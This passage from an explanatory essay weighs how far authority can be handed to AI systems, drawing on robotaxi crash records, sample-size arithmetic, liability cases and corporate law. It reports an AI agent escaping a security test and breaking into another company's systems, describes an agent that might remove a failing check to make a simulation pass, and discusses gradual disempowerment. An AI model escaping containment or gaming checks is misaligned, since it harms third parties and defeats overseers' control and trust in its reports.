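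Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals in its commercial version, had eight recorded crashes by mid-November. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, says that four involved driverless cars and four involved supervised cars with manual controls. Most were minor, such as hitting a pothole at 5 mph, although one 5 mph crash put somebody in hospital. Two million miles is too little driving to show whether Tesla's cars have serious crashes more often than human drivers do, because at the human rate for Austin, that distance would produce only about a third of a serious crash.

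### Permits and crash reports in the United States

Federal rules do not require a company to prove that its software drives well before carrying passengers. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a defect.

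On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry will consider how far the certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without conventional controls. In October the agency began assessing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones and offers three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) reports no crashes in connection with the complaint, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

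Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first, any physical contact counted. In June 2025 the agency raised the property-damage threshold to roughly the level at which human drivers must call the police, which makes future comparisons easier. According to Teoh and colleagues, two large gaps remain, because companies need not report how many miles their vehicles drive and can black out the description of a crash, sometimes completely.

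Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as a crash count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports, but this method cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. For anyone who wants authority to follow a record, making publication compulsory is an obvious first step, because otherwise the companies with the worst results have the most reason to keep them private.

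California requires more before it gives permission. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. Waymo has all these permits and, according to commission data reported by Hubbard, completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026. Tesla cannot yet offer paid driverless rides there, according to Motorhead. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices should eventually provide a record of offences that injure nobody.

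### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it is used, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, that chance must fall to 5% or less, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the calculation to road deaths. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken over 12 years. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that rate could cover 275 million in roughly 16 months.

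Waymo has already driven close to 275 million miles, but one death raises the requirement to 435 million, even if the fleet did not cause it. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The requirement also depends on the benchmark. In the IIHS data, human drivers on city streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and at that rate 136 million miles without one would be enough. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately.

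Business plans offer far fewer trials. Suppose that human managers' plans ruin a firm 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI system's plans do so less often takes 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If each plan takes five years to play out, a firm trying one plan at a time would need 295 years. A single failure raises the number of plans to 93 and the time to 465 years.

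Even then, the firm would know only that the rate was probably below 5%. To have a good chance of detecting that the system's plans ruined 3% of firms and managers' plans ruined 5%, it would need about 1,500 plans from each. The 5% is also a guess, because nobody measures managers' failure rate that precisely.

Pooling the results of many firms seems an obvious way to save time. If 59 firms adopted the system at once, they could have 59 results in five years. But firms that use one model in one economy succeed and fail partly together. If the correlation between any two of their results is ρ, n firms provide about as much information as

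n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 59 firms are worth about nine, and a thousand are worth about ten. Adding more firms hardly helps after that. A boom could make every plan succeed without showing whether the system can cope with a recession.

Testing the system on past decisions has a different problem, since its training data may include their outcomes. Simulated businesses allow many trials, but a company would still have to show that success in the simulation carries over to its own market.

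Supporters of this view can accept all of this and still delegate parts of a plan. The manufacturer's system might make 400 forecasts of component demand every quarter, and the company would learn within months how accurate they were. A good record would justify letting the system set stock levels, but not letting it choose between hydraulic and electric pumps, because that choice also depends on what competitors do and how much risk the owners want to take. On this view, people keep most strategic authority for now because there is too little evidence to justify delegating it, not because planning belongs to them by right.

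### Diagnosis in simulated patients

Medicine lies between driving and strategy. Doctors see many patients, but they may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes they never find out.

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

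The emergency cases are more relevant to delegation because they resemble ordinary work, and the gap there is still 33 percentage points. If that gap held in real emergency departments, leaving diagnosis to generalists would mean about one extra wrong diagnosis for every three patients.

There are good reasons to doubt that the full gap would hold with real patients. An earlier preprint on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), describes one such simulation, in which another language model held the case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If someone ordered a test that was not in the file, the model made up a plausible result. A real patient may be frightened or confused, forget a symptom, or get worse while waiting for a scan. A doctor in the room can also notice that a patient looks seriously ill before asking anything.

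The benchmark is also open to dispute, as it is for driving. In the 2025 preprint, the physicians could not look anything up and solved only 20% of their cases. A hospital would want to compare the system with its own doctors, who can consult specialists and colleagues. The comparison would also need to include the many patients with nothing seriously wrong, since a system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for people without them.

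The study is strong evidence for trying the system on real cases while doctors continue to decide, but not yet for letting it discharge patients. A hospital would need to test the system on about 3,000 patients without a miss to show that it misses a life-threatening condition in fewer than one patient in a thousand. An emergency department that sees 200 people a day would reach that number in 15 days, but would need more time to confirm their diagnoses.

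### Permission in stages

Requiring a proven record before a system can do the work creates a problem, because the system can build that record only by doing the work. Staged permission addresses this by starting the system on tasks where errors do little harm.

In the first stage, shadow running, the system makes decisions that nobody carries out. The manufacturer's purchasing system could propose all 5,000 daily orders for three months while the staff place their own. The company learns a good deal from plainly wrong proposals but less from reasonable disagreements, because it sees only how the staff's choice turned out.

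The second stage therefore gives the system real authority over a limited range of decisions. The company could let it place a randomly chosen 5% of small orders, or 250 a day. Random choice matters because managers might otherwise give the system the easy orders and credit it for getting them right. Suppose the staff make serious errors in 1.5% of orders and the system in 1%. The company would need about 7,700 orders from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and it would collect them in about a month.

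If people check the system's work at this stage, the company must count the errors they catch against the system. Otherwise the record will reflect the combined performance of the system and its supervisors, even though the supervisors will later be removed. The IIHS researchers did this by counting a crash against the automation if a safety driver had taken over only to avoid the collision.

Expansion comes third, and each step should be small enough for the existing record to cover. After 3,000 small orders without a serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. If an error wastes the whole order, the expected loss on a €10,000 order is then below €10. This assumes that large orders are no harder than small ones, which the company has not tested. Teoh and colleagues similarly warn that their results for Waymo may not apply to the cities it enters next.

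The company must also decide in advance when to withdraw permission. Suppose it expects four serious errors a month and suspends the system if there are ten or more. Chance alone would trigger a suspension less than once in 100 months. But if the true error rate doubled, the company would have only a 28% chance of suspending the system in any given month, and would take three or four months on average to do so. Suspending at eight errors raises that chance to 55% but causes a false alarm roughly every 20 months. A hospital should accept more false alarms than a stationery buyer because its errors can do more harm.

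Waymo's record in Los Angeles shows how hard it is to spot a decline in safety. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes there tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. But more serious crashes, in which an airbag deployed, became more frequent per mile. Waymo's earlier figures imply eight of these over 37.9 million miles by December 2025, and its June 2026 figures imply 19 over 67.1 million. The rate in the new miles was therefore almost 80% higher than before, although still about 70% below the human benchmark. With only 11 new crashes, this increase could easily be chance. A regulator who looked only at the running total would see a smaller rise, from 0.21 to 0.28 per million miles, because the older and better results dilute the new ones.

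When a system is updated, its earlier record may not apply to the new version. Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since the service began. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that each new version must pass its own safety checks before release. That is a reasonable way to run a fleet, but permission for the newest version then rests only partly on the public record and also depends on the company's internal tests.

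The manufacturer faces the same problem whenever its vendor changes the model. It can put the new version into shadow running and repeat the month of random orders, provided the vendor lets it keep using the old version during the test. A planning system cannot requalify this way, because several new versions would appear before the first plan was complete.

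## The view that the organisation that delegates must answer for the result

Supporters of this view say that an organisation that delegates a decision to an AI system should answer for the result, because it chose to use the system and expected to gain from it. They would hold the organisation responsible whether or not a person approved the decision, and even if the system had an excellent record, since such systems still sometimes fail. Answering for the result means explaining what happened, compensating the people harmed, and accepting a penalty where one is due.

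### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. The operator then answers for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers for them if it does not.

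A machine that learns while it works breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and its manufacturer wrote a sound program, but the lift has changed its settings in ways the manufacturer could not predict. Such a machine must also make some errors, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

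Matthias's argument also applies to the many current AI models that do not keep learning after release, because their developers still cannot list everything the models will do. But the argument is weaker than it seems. A robotaxi company cannot predict a particular crash, but it can estimate how many crashes its fleet will have next year, and it decides whether to run the fleet. Matthias himself concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

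An organisation can be responsible for acts that nobody in it chose. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes that no person directed each of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions. But OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed.

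Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. They gave much less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. An autopilot works correctly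 under the certification rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that officially counts as the pilot's.

Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault and that investigators had already attributed it to the manufacturer when the story became public. Her article covers a few famous accidents, so it does not show how often operators take more blame than they deserve.

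### Choosing who pays before anything goes wrong

Supporters would avoid both problems by naming the responsible body in advance, and choosing one that can prevent the harm and pay for it. A court then wouldn't have to find a person who foresaw what the system would do. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

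How careful this makes an organisation depends on how much of the harm it pays for. If a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a loss L from p to q, then an organisation that pays a share s of the loss saves money by taking the precaution only if

c < s(p − q)L

Suppose a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road costs €100 per car and prevents one death for every 20,000 cars. If courts award €5 million for a death, the camera prevents €250 of loss per car. A manufacturer that pays the whole loss will install it, but one that pays a third would save only about €83 per car and will leave it out. However, if the manufacturer pays the whole loss, the driver has less reason to watch the road.

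### Uber and the driver who pleaded guilty

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 110 metres away and travelling at 45 mph. The system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to Vasquez, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

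The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), he called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

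Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, accusing her of negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The county attorney who reviewed the case, Polk (2019), had found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, in a letter that gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019).

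Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road. Police believed she was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was reading work messages. But she could not switch on emergency braking, add a second employee or change how Uber monitored its drivers. Her conviction gave other companies little reason to do any of those things.

### Cruise and the missing sentence

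On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise later published a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. When Cruise staff briefed officials that day, they played or tried to play a full video but did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The reviewers found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone.

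Cruise's written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and spend three years under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA fined it another $1.5 million (The Car Guide, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*).

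Both fines were for what Cruise reported, not for how its car drove, and $2 million was a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits did much more damage. California suspended them 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and laid off 900 people, a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors left the robotaxi business, in which it had lost billions, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. Withdrawing a permit is a powerful sanction because a regulator can do it in weeks, whereas a lawsuit may take years.

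The case also shows that making a company answer for a driverless car's crash can be difficult in practice, because the company often holds the best evidence of what happened.

### Tesla's third of the blame

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

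In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the awards against Tesla were $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. McGee could not have added any of these features. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. Business groups, including a trade association of insurers, supported its appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They pointed out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and said that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also warned that manufacturers will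 leave out new safety features if offering one obliges them to offer several more.

That warning is reasonable, since a manufacturer that offered no driver assistance would not have faced this claim. But a driver may look away because the car steers itself, and then the manufacturer has helped create the risk. The jury divided the blame, which let it recognise the manufacturer's part without excusing McGee.

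The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce what Tesla owes to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

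### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In the American cases, courts and prosecutors divided responsibility after someone had been killed or injured, whereas the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, assigns most of it in advance.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it so they can step in immediately. Ministers must also publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

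| Who answers | For what |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | Keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself |
| Licensed operator, for journeys without anyone in the vehicle who is responsible for taking over | Detecting problems during the journey and dealing with them |
| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is able to drive | Taking over when the vehicle asks; matters other than driving, such as insurance and roadworthiness |
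| Insurer | Compensating the victim, then recovering the money from whoever was liable |

A self-driving entity must have a good reputation and sound finances. If its car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. The regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The user loses this immunity if the car prompts them to take over and they don't do so within a set period. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay first, so victims don't have to prove a fault in the software.

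The British rules would cover a case like Cruise's well. A company that withholds safety information from the regulator commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Prosecutors can also charge a person the company has named in advance.

But the immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Both were supposed to be watching the road, so neither of their cars would have counted as self-driving. Although the Act makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance feature in a way that could mislead people into thinking it needs no supervision, the person who supervises an unreliable system remains legally responsible for the driving. Moral crumple zones are most likely to form in this situation.

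The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to permit small pilot services without safety drivers from spring 2026, and aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The full scheme has therefore not yet been tested by a serious crash.

### When a board adopts an AI system's plan

Victims of road crashes are usually strangers to the company that harmed them, but when a strategy fails, much of the loss falls on the company itself and therefore on its shareholders. If the company paid the shareholders damages, they would only be getting their own money back, so company law puts duties on the directors personally.

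In Delaware, directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgement rule, a court will not second-guess even a bad decision if the directors were properly informed, had no conflict of interest, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was good for the company. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union lost this protection because they had approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation, without reading the agreement.

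Suppose the manufacturer's board approves its AI system's plan for the €60 million electric pump plant after spending 20 minutes on it. If the plant fails, shareholders could argue that the directors never informed themselves. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on suitable experts, but it refers to a "person", so an AI system's output probably does not qualify by itself. A report by a finance director who had tested the forecast probably would qualify.

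Careless directors may still owe no damages, because Delaware has let companies waive directors' liability for damages for breaching the duty of care since 1986, and most large companies have done so. The waiver does not cover bad faith.

The duty of oversight applies after the decision. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and must not ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that let an AI agent run a factory without any safety reports would face a similar risk. But the duty does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk, so in 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's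 directors had failed in their oversight by missing the danger of subprime mortgages.

In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement as well as reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice from anyone or anything, but they must make up their own minds.

South Africa's King V, a corporate governance code published in October 2025, calls for clear accountability for the effects of AI, human oversight, and a way to override AI systems. A code is weaker than a statute, but directors can also be personally liable under the Companies Act. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports the opinion of Elani Vogel, a manager at the consultancy Loxton Forensics, that directors who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgement rule. The rule protects directors only if they took reasonable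 steps to inform themselves, dealt properly with any financial conflict of interest, and had a rational basis for believing that the decision served the company.

Davison also cites a 1980 South African judgment, which allows directors to rely on information but not to accept it blindly. An article from the University of Fort Hare argues further that directors can delegate their duties only to a human or a legal entity, and an AI system is neither. On that reading, a South African company could not shift any responsibility by giving a system like Kazakhstan's SKAI a seat on its board. Vogel suggests having human experts check an AI system's output before the board considers it. This helps if the directors then question the experts, but otherwise they are relying on both the system and the experts without having examined either.

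Avoiding AI may also become risky for directors. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) predicts that courts and investors may begin to judge directors by what they could have found out with AI. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards. If the prediction proves right, a board could face criticism both for following a bad system and for ignoring a good one.

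### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

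Under these rules, a patient harmed because a defective dispatch system sent too little help could claim compensation from its developer. But not every error is a defect, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the invented ambulance service, the AI system erred in 2% of cases and the dispatchers in 3%. The system's developer could argue that people are not entitled to expect an error rate below 2%, while a patient could reply that a rival's system errs in only 1% of cases.

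The directive makes the developer responsible in most cases, and a user becomes responsible mainly by substantially modifying the product. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove that organisations using AI, as well as developers, were at fault.

Neither the manufacturer's company nor its workers could use the new directive to recover losses from a bad strategy. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and loss or corruption of data they do not use for work at all. The company could sue its AI vendor under their contract, but software contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a vendor that charged €200,000 a year would owe at most about €200,000 for its part in a €60 million mistake.

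### What insurance adds

Insurance helps ensure that victims get paid, and it can give a company a reason to take precautions. If an insurer charges less to cover a purchasing agent whose spending the bank limits independently, the company saves money as soon as it sets up that limit. Matthias mentions insurance as one way societies spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

An insurer needs a record of past results to set a fair price. A robotaxi fleet produces thousands of claims and near misses, but an AI planning system may produce one result in four years. Liability insurance for directors is widely available, but it usually pays for the directors' legal defence and any settlement, so the threat of personal liability deters them less.

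Shared models cause a further problem for insurers. In the earlier example, a thousand firms use one AI model, which has a 0.5% chance each year of ruining them all. If one insurer covers each firm for €10 million, the expected claims are €50 million a year, and a premium of €50,000 per firm covers them on average. But in the year the model fails, the insurer owes €10 billion, or 200 years of premiums. Insurers therefore have reason to avoid such policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI.

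### Paying too late

The most obvious objection is that compensation can't restore a life and comes only after the harm, sometimes long after. Herzberg died in 2018, and the criminal case ended in 2023. Benavides Leon died in 2019, and Tesla was still contesting the damages in 2026.

Supporters reply that the prospect of paying changes what organisations do beforehand. This works less directly for an AI agent than for an employee. An employee who considers hiding a problem knows she could lose her job, whereas an agent has no job to lose. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the check that reveals the error. The prospect of a later lawsuit against the laboratory would not deter the agent.

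DeBardeleben therefore argues that organisations must turn their liability into controls that operate before the agent acts. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it, and the controls should become stricter as actions become harder to reverse. This is a sensible reply, but it makes the view depend on supervision, because liability gives the organisation a reason to build controls but does not ensure that they work.

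### Losses that nobody can trace

If the pump plant failed, the cause would be harder to establish than in a car crash, where courts can usually determine which car hit whom. No one could tell from weak sales alone whether the AI system's forecast was to blame, and the directors who approved the plant may have left by then. A shareholder would also have to prove that a more careful board would have rejected the plan.

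One reply is to judge how the board decided, as courts already do under the business judgement rule. Before approving the plant, the directors could record the two or three assumptions the plant depends on, who tested them, and what result would make the board stop. A court or a new owner could then check whether the board had exercised its own judgement, and would not have to settle why the plant failed. But an AI system can also write these records, so detailed minutes would not prove that the directors had discussed the decision for more than a few minutes.

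This reply also does little for people outside the boardroom. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so if the plan closes a plant, its 400 workers generally cannot sue on the ground that the strategy was careless. They may have rights to notice, consultation and redundancy pay, but those rights do not depend on how good the strategy was.

### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If its assets are A and it might cause a harm H with probability p, the most it can expect to pay is

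p × min(H, A)

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a start-up with €20 million runs an AI agent that could cause €2 billion of damage to other companies' systems. A safeguard that costs €1 million would lower the probability of this damage by one percentage point. It would prevent €20 million of expected harm but reduce the start-up's own expected loss by only €200,000, because the start-up can lose no more than the €20 million it has. It therefore has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage.

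Compulsory insurance is one remedy, because the insurer would have to price the whole risk and could insist on the safeguard. Regulators can also require enough capital before they give permission, and Britain's requirement that self-driving entities have sound finances is a mild version. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US nuclear operator buys insurance, and all of them contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. This gives the operators a reason to care about each other's safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, although one mistake in a widely used model might produce claims against many of them at once.

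Every such scheme has an upper limit, and the Price-Anderson Act also caps what the nuclear industry has to pay. Above the limit, either the public pays or the victims go uncompensated. When a harm is too large for any insurer or government to cover, liability gives the organisation almost no extra reason to be careful, and only measures that prevent the harm are useful.

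## The view that the handover as a whole needs limits

Supporters of overall limits argue that thousands of transfers of authority to AI systems can each make sense to the people who approve them and still, added together, leave people unable to change course. This might be the worst result of delegation, and no court could trace it to a single organisation or reverse it with a fine. Supporters therefore want to limit how much authority passes to AI systems in total, or how quickly, as well as setting rules for individual transfers.

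Suppose the manufacturer puts an AI system in charge of its purchasing, and later its capital budget, because the system makes fewer errors than its staff. Its bank lets another system decide on loans, its suppliers let theirs decide which parts to keep making, and the local college lets one plan its courses. Each system has a good record and a supervisor. The board then decides, against its own system's advice, to keep the hydraulic pump plant open, but the bank's system refuses the loan, the suppliers' systems have discontinued the parts it needs, and the college no longer trains hydraulic engineers. The board still has authority over its company, but decisions made by systems elsewhere greatly limit what it can do with that authority.

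### From useful systems to powerless people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems depend on people's work. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because her own employer needs her. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour.

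If AI systems take over most of this work, the dependence ends, and the deliberate controls weaken too. Workers gain little by striking if their employer can replace them with software, and a boycott has little effect if the customers have no money. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Voters can now make a government restrain an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such checks to fail as well, because companies could use their growing profits to influence policy and public opinion.

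This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. In the milder outcome, people stay rich, perhaps living on dividends or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

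### Why firms might not hold back

Competition drives much of the handover. A firm that keeps strict human oversight may decide more slowly than rivals that do not. AI systems are also easy to copy, while experts take years to train, and employing people brings taxes and legal duties that apply to few AI systems.

Suppose two pump makers each earn €10 million a year, and each has a committee that reviews its AI systems' plans. If one drops its committee, it moves faster and takes customers from the other, so it earns €13 million and the other earns €6 million. If both drop their committees, neither gains customers, and unreviewed mistakes reduce each firm's earnings to €9 million. Each firm earns more without a committee whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up €1 million worse off. A rule requiring both firms to keep their committees would prevent this loss.

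This result depends on review being worth its cost. If both firms earned €11 million without committees, dropping the committees would be good business, and a rule against it would need another justification, such as preventing harm to workers or the public. Evidence that firms are delegating quickly does not by itself show that they are caught in such a trap.

### Whether people can take authority back

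Institutions have adapted to new technology before. Industrial countries introduced factory safety laws and unemployment insurance, and Britain passed its law on self-driving vehicles before it had a commercial robotaxi service. Voters could likewise tax AI profits and share them out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who are losing their incomes can still vote, and they might vote to interrupt that progress.

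Kulveit and colleagues answer that even the most abhorrent regimes of the past relied on people, which limited how badly they could treat those people for long. Oil states offer a partial test of this, since their governments can manage without taxing citizens' work. Many are authoritarian. Norway has remained democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes wages. Its example suggests that institutions can survive oil money if they are strong before it arrives, but not that they can be rebuilt afterwards.

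Owners can also withdraw authority from an AI system, which has no employment contract or union. But a board that considers only the company's money will take authority back only when leaving it with the system would cost more. In the first year, the manufacturer still employs its purchasing staff, and taking purchasing back might cost €1 million in delays. After five years, the company would have to find and train new buyers, which might cost €20 million. The board would then tolerate a fault expected to cost €15 million, although it would have switched the system off for the same fault in the first year. If many companies used the same faulty model, they would all need buyers at once, and the cost would be even higher.

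California could suspend Cruise's permits within weeks partly because San Francisco still had plenty of human drivers. A company can keep a similar fallback by paying for it in advance. If the manufacturer's staff placed a random 5% of its 5,000 daily orders by hand, at ten minutes each, it would need about five full-time buyers. In an emergency, they could place the most urgent orders and train other staff to help, though they could not take over all the orders. A rival that employs no buyers saves those salaries, so competition also discourages this precaution.

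### Handoff inside AI companies

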